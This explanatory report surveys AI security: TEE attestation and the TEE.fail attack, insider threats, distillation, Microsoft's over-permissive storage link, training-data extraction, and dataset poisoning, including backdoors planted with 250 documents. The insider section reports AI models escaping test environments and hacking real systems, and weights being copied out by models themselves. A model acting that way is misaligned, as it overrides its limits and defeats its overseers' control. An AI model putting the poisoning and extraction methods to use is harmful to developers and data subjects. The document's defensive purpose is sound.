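In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its security was not good enough for its next model and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the delay and said that no security incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, it could run past January if progress is unsatisfactory.

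*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had set a stricter standard for its next generation of models than it was then meeting. That is unusually frank for a company with a commercial interest in seeming secure. In the passage, Amodei does not identify a weakness or a level to be reached, so outsiders cannot tell from it how large the gap was. One reader of the post asked whether the pause was simply a natural break between stages of training.

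Delaying the training run makes some sense as a security measure. Once new weights exist, the laboratory has to protect every copy, and it cannot recall a stolen one. Rebuilding the storage and access systems is easier before then.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

An ordinary key service checks which server is requesting a key. Confidential computing also checks what the server is running, and is meant to keep the decrypted weights from the server's own administrators. This is useful to a laboratory that rents machines from a cloud company. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the technology separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes.

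Phone TEEs struggle with large models, but server TEEs can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer running on part of a physical one. The process usually works as follows:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip. Other software on the server, including the cloud company's, sees only scrambled data.
2. As the software loads, the processor computes hashes of it.
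3. The processor puts these hashes in a statement and signs it with an attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip. The statement also includes a random number that the key service has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and a public key created inside the virtual machine.
4. The key service checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
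5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data keys with the virtual machine's public key and sends them. Only that virtual machine can read them.
6. The virtual machine checks a similar statement from the AI chip, opens an encrypted channel to it and loads the weights.

The signed statement, called an attestation, limits what an attacker who controls an approved server can do. If the attacker replaces the software with a version that copies the weights to disk, the software's hash changes and the key service refuses the request.

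An attestation, like a digital signature, does not show that what it covers is secure. The hash still matches if the approved program has a flaw that lets a customer read its memory, or a forgotten debugging command that prints the weights. The laboratory therefore has to keep the approved program small enough to examine. It also has to guard the list of approved hashes as carefully as the old list of servers, because an insider who can add an entry can have the keys sent to their own software.

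The Weight Custody Manifest of September 2026 applies this sequence of attestation and key release to model weights. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from working hardware. It could therefore test whether the key-release rules work as intended, such as by refusing software with the wrong hash, but not whether the hardware producing the attestations is trustworthy. An attack published a year earlier had given reasons to doubt such hardware.

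### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD server TEEs. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory chips and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000, and CyberInsider noted that some of the parts were second-hand. The attacker needs physical access to the server.

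The attack exploits the fact that the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If K is the key, A the memory address and P the data, the memory chip receives

C = E_K(A, P)

Writing the same data to the same address twice therefore produces the same C. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still see that a value has stayed the same or returned to an earlier one.

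This method is most useful when the data has few possible values. If a program keeps a number from 0 to 15 at one address, alone in its block of memory, only 16 different ciphertexts can appear there. An observer who can work out from the program's behaviour which number produced each ciphertext can read the number from then on. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext for low-entropy data.

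A dictionary of whole 256-bit keys would be impossibly large, but cryptographic software often works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and those small parts may be guessable. The researchers used such leaks to recover keys. Model weights are harder to read this way because a block of memory usually holds several of them and has too many possible values. Stealing a key that unlocks the weights is more practical.

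The chip could prevent repetition by mixing a counter n into each encryption and changing it at every write:

C = E_K(A, n, P)

It would then have to store the counters and protect them from tampering. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 250 gigabytes for 2 terabytes of memory, and each access would take extra work. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links changes in the design of TEEs to their move from PCs to servers, where they protect entire virtual machines, not just small enclaves. AMD had already added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops other software on the server from reading the encrypted memory. It did not stop the interposer, which reads the data from the wires.

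#### Forged attestations

The most serious consequence for weights is the theft of attestation keys. With a key from a genuine processor, an attacker can sign a statement that approved software is running inside a TEE when ordinary software is running unprotected. The key service verifies the signature and sends the data keys.

SecurityWeek reported that stolen attestation keys could also be used to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips. Nvidia's design relies on the main processor's TEE to protect the software that controls the AI chip. With the stolen keys, an attacker can forge the attestation for that software without breaking into the chip. The weights can then pass through a machine whose memory the attacker can read, even though the chip is genuine and its own attestation is correct.

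Intel and AMD both responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel had taken the same position on two earlier interposer attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which worked on an older generation of memory.

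This position is defensible. The companies designed these TEEs mainly to stop hostile software, including software run by a cloud company's administrators. Resisting someone who can attach equipment to the circuit board requires different, more expensive hardware, and data centres already have guards and locked cages.

Attestation is meant to reassure a customer who cannot see the machine, but whoever runs the machine has physical access to it. Guards at the laboratory's own data centre may not help either, because an attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key and use it to pass the key service's checks. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service, but the TEE was meant to protect the weights even from someone who had both.

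A laboratory can close part of this gap without new chips by having its key service accept attestations only from processors it has recorded in its own buildings. A key from a server bought elsewhere is then useless, so the attacker has to tamper with one of the recorded machines. The laboratory can also revoke an attestation key it knows to be stolen, but a passive interposer may leave no sign of the theft.

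A full repair would probably need different memory encryption or physical protection in future hardware. In March 2026, five months after the disclosure, Thiergart and colleagues still listed the exclusion of physical attacks as a gap in commercial chips. In their draft, they ask for tamper protection wherever an AI chip holds unencrypted data, including its memory and computing cores, and suggest that the chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. They advise laboratories to negotiate with chip companies at the design stage, because such features take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, also recommends research on dedicated hardware protection for weights, for uses such as national security where a TEE is not secure enough.

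### Insiders with valid access

Even a perfect TEE would not protect the weights from the people who decide which software is approved. Some engineers need to change that software, and some researchers need to study the weights directly. Criminals or a foreign government can bribe or threaten these people, or get their own recruit hired.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, he copied text from confidential files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files concerned chips and the software that coordinates them, not model weights. A limit on outbound data would have done little to stop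 him, because documents are small, but it would be a much greater obstacle to an employee trying to upload terabytes.

The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Employees at the lowest level get a new background check every 18 months, and those at the highest every 13 months. The draft also requires two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models and for unescorted work in the rooms that house them, so a bribed employee would have to recruit or deceive a colleague. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies can learn only a limited amount about their employees, and that a laboratory might need government help to vet them against threats from the most capable states.

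Laboratories are also giving outsiders more access. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Outside evaluators can find dangers that the company has missed or would rather not disclose. They may not need access to the weights, and an interface that returns only outputs would keep the added risk small.

The models themselves may also be an insider threat. AI systems now write and run code inside the companies that make them, and the SL5 draft considers the possibility that one might try to copy its own weights out. Johnson writes that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments, in some cases hacking into real systems in pursuit of an objective. These escapes suggest that laboratories should treat a model's credentials like those of an employee they do not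 fully trust, although escaping a test environment is not the same as stealing weights. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its measures for blocking harmful actions by models used within the company. Many of the SL5 measures would hinder a model as much as a spy, but none in the draft is designed specifically for models.

### Copying a model through its answers

None of these measures prevents model extraction, because the attacker trains another model on the original's answers without accessing the weight file. Developers also use this technique, called distillation, legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

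On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, MeriTalk reports. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also sets out which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

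This is a much larger allegation than the 2011 case of copied search results. It comes from governments with access to intelligence, but also from one side of a commercial and political rivalry. The totals do not measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation rather than the companies' own research.

A limit on outbound traffic would not help, because the amount of data involved is too small. Ten billion tokens, at four bytes each, come to 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of the 2-terabyte model, and would take about 11 hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. A company that sells access to its model has to send far more text than this to its honest customers. If the reported billions of tokens came from millions of interactions, the average interaction had perhaps a thousand tokens, which is normal for a long answer.

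Developers' remaining defences apply to accounts and outputs. They can verify who their customers are, look for groups of accounts that send coordinated questions, and restrict those that behave like data collectors. Each of these has the base-rate problem described earlier, since a researcher who runs a large set of test questions may look much like a distiller. Developers can also withhold the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this to save outbound bandwidth. It would also deprive a competitor of useful training material, but would make it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer.

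A distilled model is not an exact copy, and opinions differ on how much that matters. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that a competitor could gain abilities in reasoning, coding and acting as an agent without paying the full cost of developing them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that companies which build on distillation should have little confidence in the reliability of their models, especially as detection improves. His argument relies partly on improvements to defences that do not yet work well, and a competitor may accept a less reliable copy if it is much cheaper to make.

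## Encrypted training data and Microsoft's exposed storage account

Training data is often harder to secure than model weights, because researchers need to read it, correct it and share parts of it. Many keep it in cloud storage alongside other files. In June 2023 the security company Wiz told Microsoft that its AI researchers had shared much more than they intended, through a link on a public web page that gave access to a whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

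### A link with too many permissions

The page was on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Microsoft's researchers were giving away image-recognition models there and told readers to download them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the private files included backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

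Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the exposed data included the backups and the messages, and added that both employees had since left the company. It said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft does not mention the passwords, so it is unclear whether they still worked. Neither company breaks down the 38 terabytes, so it is hard to say how much was training data.

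The researchers published the link on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, so the link had worked for nearly three years. Neither company reports that anyone misused it, but neither says whether the account kept logs that would have shown misuse.

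Microsoft's own scanner, which searches the company's public code for leaked credentials, had found this link earlier, but the system wrongly recorded the finding as a false alarm.

The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lists what its holder may do and includes a code showing that the list is genuine. If P is the list of permissions and K is the storage account's secret key, the code is

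s = HMAC(K, P)

where HMAC is a type of hash that depends on a key as well as a message. Azure recomputes s for each request and compares it with the one in the link. Someone who changes the expiry date in P cannot produce the matching code without K.

This check worked as designed, but P covered the entire account and allowed "full control". A visitor could therefore have deleted files as well as read them, or replaced the public models with malicious ones.

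Tokens like this are hard to track. The creator's browser computes the code, so Azure has no record of the token, and the account still looks private to an administrator. To cancel the token, the owner has to replace K, which also cancels every other token signed with K.

### Why encryption at rest would not have helped

Neither company mentions encryption in its description of the exposure, but the files were almost certainly encrypted. Microsoft's *Azure Storage encryption for data at rest* (2020), dated a month before the link appeared, states that Azure encrypts every file written after 20 October 2017 and that customers cannot turn this off. A background process was encrypting the older files.

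When a stranger followed the link, Azure checked the token, fetched the key, decrypted the file and sent it, so the stranger never needed an encryption key. The connection was probably encrypted too, but that only protects the file from eavesdroppers on the way to the stranger's computer.

AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* describes the same behaviour in Amazon's cloud storage service, where a shared link "works the same way for both encrypted and unencrypted objects".

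Encryption at rest helps when an attacker gets the stored bytes without going through the service that decrypts them. Microsoft gives the example of someone who removes a hard drive during maintenance and connects it to another computer. It also protects a disk that a data centre discards, or a backup copied in encrypted form without the keys. It does not protect a backup that someone downloads through the service, because the service decrypts the files first.

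Encryption also makes disposal easier. Overwriting 38 terabytes at 200 megabytes per second takes more than two days, while destroying the only copy of a 32-byte key takes a moment and leaves the data just as unreadable. This method, called cryptographic erasure, fails if someone has kept another copy of the key. Microsoft warns that a key restored from backup in a second vault continues to work after the owner disables the first.

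Encryption at rest does not stop an attacker who has a leaked link, a stolen password or a malicious program on a training machine, because the attacker can request files as an authorised user would. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation for Azure Stack Hub, a version of Azure that customers run in their own buildings, that the product's encryption at rest does not protect against someone taking data out while the system is running.

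### Who holds the key

A customer who wants more protection can take over some of the key management. The main options differ in who can decrypt the files, and therefore in what someone with a leaked link could read.

| Arrangement | Who controls the key | Who decrypts | What a leaked link reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service-managed key | Cloud company | Cloud company | Readable files |
| Customer-managed key | Customer, through a key vault | Cloud company | Readable files, until the customer disables the key |
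| Key sent with each request | Customer | Cloud company | Nothing readable without the key |
| Encryption before upload | Customer | Customer | Encrypted files |

Service-managed keys are the default and need no effort from the customer. Microsoft's *Data encryption models* describes them as suitable for most uses but says they do not let an organisation put different people in charge of its storage and its keys.

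Customer-managed keys allow that separation, but they would not have stopped the leak. As Microsoft describes the process, the storage account uses its own identity to have the key vault unwrap the data key. The vault therefore checks whether the storage account may use the key, not whether the person requesting the file may do so.

In an emergency, the customer can disable the key, which makes every attempt to read the files fail, including attempts by the customer's own staff. If the key is permanently lost, the data is too, so Microsoft advises customers to disable keys instead of deleting them.

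Amazon's key management service adds a second check by requiring separate permission to use the encryption key, so an employee who can reach the storage but not the key cannot read the files. This would help less with a shared link, which normally carries the permissions of the person who created it, including any permission to use the key.

In the third arrangement, the customer sends the key with each request and the cloud service uses it to encrypt or decrypt the file. A stranger who has only the link cannot read the file. But the service handles the key during each request, and every program that reads the data needs a copy of the key. Since April 2026 Amazon has disabled this option by default for new storage containers, though customers can turn it back on.

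Encryption before upload gives the strongest secrecy of the four, because the cloud company never receives the key. If the two employees had encrypted their backups this way, visitors to the link would have downloaded files they could not read. The researchers could still have left the public models unencrypted. However, the cloud service can do less with encrypted data, and the customer has to deliver the key safely to each machine that needs it. If the key were left in an unencrypted computer backup in the same account, visitors could use it to decrypt the files.

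Even encrypting the files before upload would not have stopped a visitor from deleting them. It can reveal changes to them, however, if the software uses a newer form of encryption that includes a check value. According to Microsoft's *Explore Azure Storage security features*, version 2 of Azure's client-side encryption tools uses such a form (AES in Galois/Counter Mode), while version 1 used an older one.

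Keeping the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends, would have been a simpler remedy. The same faulty token would then have exposed only files that were already public, though a visitor could still have replaced them. Microsoft advises limiting each token to the files and actions its user needs, and setting it to expire within an hour. That is too short for a download link on a permanent web page, so it is better to keep public files in storage that anyone can read but only the owner can change.

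Microsoft now recommends that customers block requests authorised with the account key, which would disable tokens like this one, but it still permits such requests by default. The security company Trend Micro described another case besides the 2023 leak, involving tokens with excessive permissions in the system that distributed PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance tool for Windows.

### The May 2025 guidance

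The guide to AI data security that the NSA and its partners published in May 2025 recommends ten practices, including encryption. The leak shows why encryption should be combined with the others, since Azure was probably already encrypting the leaked files at rest and in transit.

Of the ten practices, the most relevant to the leak is classifying data by sensitivity and controlling access accordingly. An organisation that did this strictly would not keep employees' computer backups in the same account as public downloads. Regular risk assessments, also on the list, might have revealed a link valid for 30 years. None of the ten deals specifically with shared links, so an organisation could follow the advice on encryption and certified storage devices and still expose data through a link, as Microsoft did.

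The guide also asks organisations to record where data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no changes to earlier entries. It recommends signing datasets with methods that resist quantum computers. Before staff reuse or discard a drive, the guide says they should erase it by destroying its encryption key, overwriting it or using the drive's own erase function.

Some of the advice aims to reduce the harm if data leaks. Masking, for example, replaces sensitive details with realistic substitutes, such as an invented name for a real one. This suits a bank's transaction records better than its face photographs, because a liveness model has to learn from real faces.

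The guide also suggests federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model, but those changes still contain information about the records. The guide therefore recommends combining federated learning with secure multi-party computation, which splits each number so that no single participant can read it. To hide the number 7, for example, a program could give one participant 19 and another −12. If the program splits a second number the same way, each participant can add its own two pieces, and combining their results gives the correct sum. Multiplication is harder because the participants have to exchange messages, so a slow network can delay training.

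The guide warns that the computing power these techniques require may limit their use. It is advisory and leaves each organisation to decide how much protection its data needs.

### Training without exposing the data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so it never has to decrypt the training data. If E(a) and E(b) are encrypted numbers, the computer can combine them into E(a + b) or E(ab) without learning a or b. Training a model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a cloud company could in principle train one for the bank without seeing the photographs. The finished weights would also be encrypted, and only the bank could decrypt them.

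The most obvious drawback is the extra storage needed. In CKKS, a scheme often used for machine learning, a typical encrypted block consists of two lists of 32,768 numbers, each about 880 bits long. The block takes up 7.2 megabytes and holds 16,384 ordinary numbers, so each ordinary number takes about 440 bytes. A colour value in an unencrypted photograph takes one byte, so a million photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would grow from about 150 gigabytes to 66 terabytes.

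Computing on encrypted data is also slow. Each encrypted number includes a little random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The computer has to refresh the number through a long calculation called bootstrapping before the noise makes the answer unreadable. Comparisons such as "is this value above zero?" are also awkward, so designers usually replace them with approximations built from additions and multiplications. These difficulties make the method more realistic for small models than for large ones.

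CACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle* suggests homomorphic encryption for training but gives no figures for the extra time or storage this would require. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) lists data encryption as a possible defence against both theft from the cloud and tampering with training data. To protect against tampering, encryption also needs a check value.

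Training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) should take far less computing time, because the processor works on decrypted data. Once the TEE has passed attestation, it receives the data key and decrypts the photographs. At 2 gigabytes per second, a plausible speed for one processor core, decrypting 150 gigabytes takes 75 seconds.

Moving data between chips adds a larger delay, since each transfer needs encryption too. When several chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange corrections that are about as large as the model. Over an encrypted link that carries 10 gigabytes per second, one exchange would take 2 milliseconds for a 20-megabyte liveness model and 1.6 seconds for a language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. These are rough calculations, not measurements, and engineers can hide some of the delay by computing during the transfer. They suggest that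 the bank's model is a much easier case than a large language model.

A TEE also requires more trust than homomorphic encryption. The bank has to trust the chip, and the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets. With homomorphic encryption, the bank has to trust only the mathematics and the computers that hold its key.

### What the model remembers

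Both methods protect the data during training, but the finished model may still reveal some of it. Language models learn to predict text, and sometimes the easiest way to predict a passage is to memorise it. An attacker can then recover the passage by prompting the model to generate text, without accessing the original file.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 6 billion weights, an email header with a blank sender, recipient and subject 5,000 times. They collected the email addresses in the replies and checked them against the model's training data, which included emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They found an average of 374 different matching addresses across three runs, or roughly one for every 13 prompts.

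The check matters because language models readily generate plausible but fake addresses. Even so, some of the 374 may have been correct by chance. Company addresses tend to follow a pattern, so a model that has learned the pattern could produce a real employee's address by combining a common first name and surname.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes counting a passage as memorised only if the model is more likely to produce it than similar text that was not in its training data. In one of the paper's comparisons, models reproduced training text and new text at nearly the same rate, because they were copying both from the prompt.

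Long passages are more convincing evidence of what a model was trained on than short addresses, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce hundreds of words by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) relies on this to study commercial models whose training data is secret. The researchers supplied a short opening, followed by general requests to continue, and obtained long, nearly exact passages from books.

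Safety training does not remove memorised training data from a model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style, after which it produced training data at 150 times its normal rate. They also extracted gigabytes of training data from open models with existing techniques.

Training data can also be extracted from models that work with data other than ordinary text. In October 2026, *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* reported recovering long DNA sequences from the outputs of Evo 2 7B, a model that predicts DNA much as a language model predicts words. Earlier work on such models had tried to recover test sequences planted in the training data. This attack recovered naturally occurring training sequences from the model as its developers had released it.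 The researchers checked the length, accuracy and complexity of each match, because repetitive DNA can match by accident. Evo 2 was trained on published genomes, so the result mainly matters to anyone who trains a similar model on patients' DNA.

Differential privacy is the best-known defence that limits memorisation during training. The training program limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise to each change. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is the training method and S is any set of possible results, the basic guarantee is

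P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller the number ε, the stronger the protection. With ε = 1, including a customer's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If a model trained without the record had a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing the customer's phone number, a model trained with it would have at most about a 2.7-in-1,000 chance. Practical versions usually allow a small extra chance of failure. More noise gives more privacy but tends to make the model less accurate.

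The guarantee also weakens if the same information appears in several records. Ten copies raise the limit from e to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to be useful. The bank would therefore have to remove duplicates or count all of a customer's records as one.

An attacker who can add to the training data may be able to make the model memorise someone else's record. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes how to do this without seeing the record. The poisoned examples make the model assign low probability to close alternatives to the record, so that memorising the exact record becomes the best way to predict it. In the best results, the attack extracted 100% of the targeted records from language models and 90% from models that handle both images and text.

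Differential privacy stopped that attack, but the researchers then designed another that got past it by examining how the model scores slightly different versions of the secret. The second attack is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which limits leakage without eliminating it and may allow a good deal when ε is large. To judge the privacy of its customers' records, the bank therefore has to consider who else contributed to the training data as well as how it stores the records.

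## Checking that public datasets and model files are unaltered

Developers get much of their training data from strangers on the web. The largest public datasets of captioned pictures are lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption. The pictures themselves take up too much space to pass around (several hundred terabytes for the five billion entries in LAION-5B), and copyright or privacy law may prevent the compilers from distributing them. A developer downloads the list and then collects the pictures from the websites that host them, perhaps years after the compilers did. Whoever controls one of those websites can change its pictures in the meantime.

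### Buying part of a dataset

A website's owner rents its domain name, such as example.com, and loses it if they don't renew. Anyone can then rent the name and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and a developer who downloads it later see different pictures at the same address. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are stored in the dataset's list.

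The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how many pictures an attacker could control on a given budget. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled larger shares, especially of old face datasets like those a bank might use to train a face matcher.

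| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

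Newly released lists of image links can also include expired domains. Carlini and colleagues tested COYO-700M on the day it came out and found that an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. This was possible because the list had taken nearly a year to compile, and some domains had expired in that time.

The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the domain changes owners. The researchers checked whether people were still downloading them by buying six domains from each dataset and logging the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of its requests were for those pictures. In six months, they recorded more than 800 such downloads that they could have poisoned.

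"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also reports a test of how much harm a few altered pictures can do. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with captions. The model mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable, worked more than 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because training at this scale is expensive and the first result covers only ten kinds of object.

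Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original pictures, one domain had a new owner and changed pictures, but the owner was using it to show advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that hosted at least one changed picture.

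### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the software copies the article first, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently.

The software copies articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would reach most of them. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors undid changes, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would get into the copy. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits. Their estimates ignore the bans that would probably stop anyone who vandalised thousands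 of articles, so they are more worrying when an attacker targets a single article and can try again when the next copy is made.

A hash would not reveal a malicious edit in a copy of Wikipedia, since the copy matches what Wikipedia published. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day. Because editors take 2.5 hours on average to review an edit, this would protect about 90% of articles. They also suggested holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, about half are undone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither measure catches an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

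### What a hash check accepts and rejects

For lists of links, the proposed defence is the hash check described earlier, applied to each picture. When the compiler adds a picture x, the list also records

h = H(x)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The developer's software later downloads whatever is at the address, x′, and keeps it only if H(x′) = h. A substituted picture fails. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so hashes for all of LAION-400M add about 13 gigabytes, which is little compared with the pictures.

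After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, six began publishing SHA-256 hashes. Two face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but most people who downloaded them were probably not checking them. The researchers examined six popular download scripts for each of the two, and only one of the six checked the hashes. They therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes of their images.

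The check also rejects much good data. Conceptual Captions 3M listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have excluded 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still available. Nearly all of these changes were presumably harmless, since the search for attacks on this dataset had found none. Websites routinely resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and any such edit changes the hash.

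A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints, would keep most of the resized copies. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But attackers can defeat this check by adjusting a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matches the original's. A developer who relies on links must therefore choose between losing data and accepting changes that nobody has examined. Storing the pictures centrally avoids this choice, where it is legal and affordable.

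Hashes also miss pictures that were already bad when the hashes were recorded, which matters most when maintainers add hashes years after compiling the dataset. Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original picture files, so Carlini and colleagues could not get them, and the dataset's published hashes presumably describe a later download. If an attacker had replaced a picture before that download, the check would accept the replacement and reject the original.

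The defence also assumes that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has broken into their systems. Someone who can edit the list can replace an address, a caption and a hash together. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the entries, which would at least make it harder to give one developer a different list from everyone else's.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoning mainly as a percentage of the training data. That made large language models seem safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

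The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, normally on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with a piece of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The team repeated each combination of settings three times because training involves chance.

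They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the same number of documents was effective even when their share of the text fell by a factor of more than 20.

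Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also further trained a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

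These experiments are far from an attack on a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Developers also give a chatbot much more training after the stage that the team poisoned, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would remain afterwards. Earlier studies that they cite are inconclusive. Their own German backdoor weakened slowly during further training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

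Even so, the results undermine any check that looks only at proportions. Suppose that a laboratory's reviewers read m documents chosen at random from a collection of N, of which k are poisoned. Their chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

At 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest model's training text amounts to 12 million documents and the largest model's to 260 million. Reviewers who read 10,000 documents would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 250 in the smaller collection, but only a 1% chance in the larger one. They would have to read about 3.1 million documents to have a 95% chance in the larger collection. A rule that allows 0.1% of the text to be suspicious is even weaker, since it would let about 155,000 documents like those in the experiment into the larger collection.

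Checking for particular content is more likely to find poisoned text. Software can search a collection for passages of nonsense, or for an odd phrase that appears in hundreds of otherwise unrelated documents. Either search would probably have found the gibberish attack, but poisoned text that reads normally would be harder to spot. Developers can also record where each document came from and limit how many they accept from one source.

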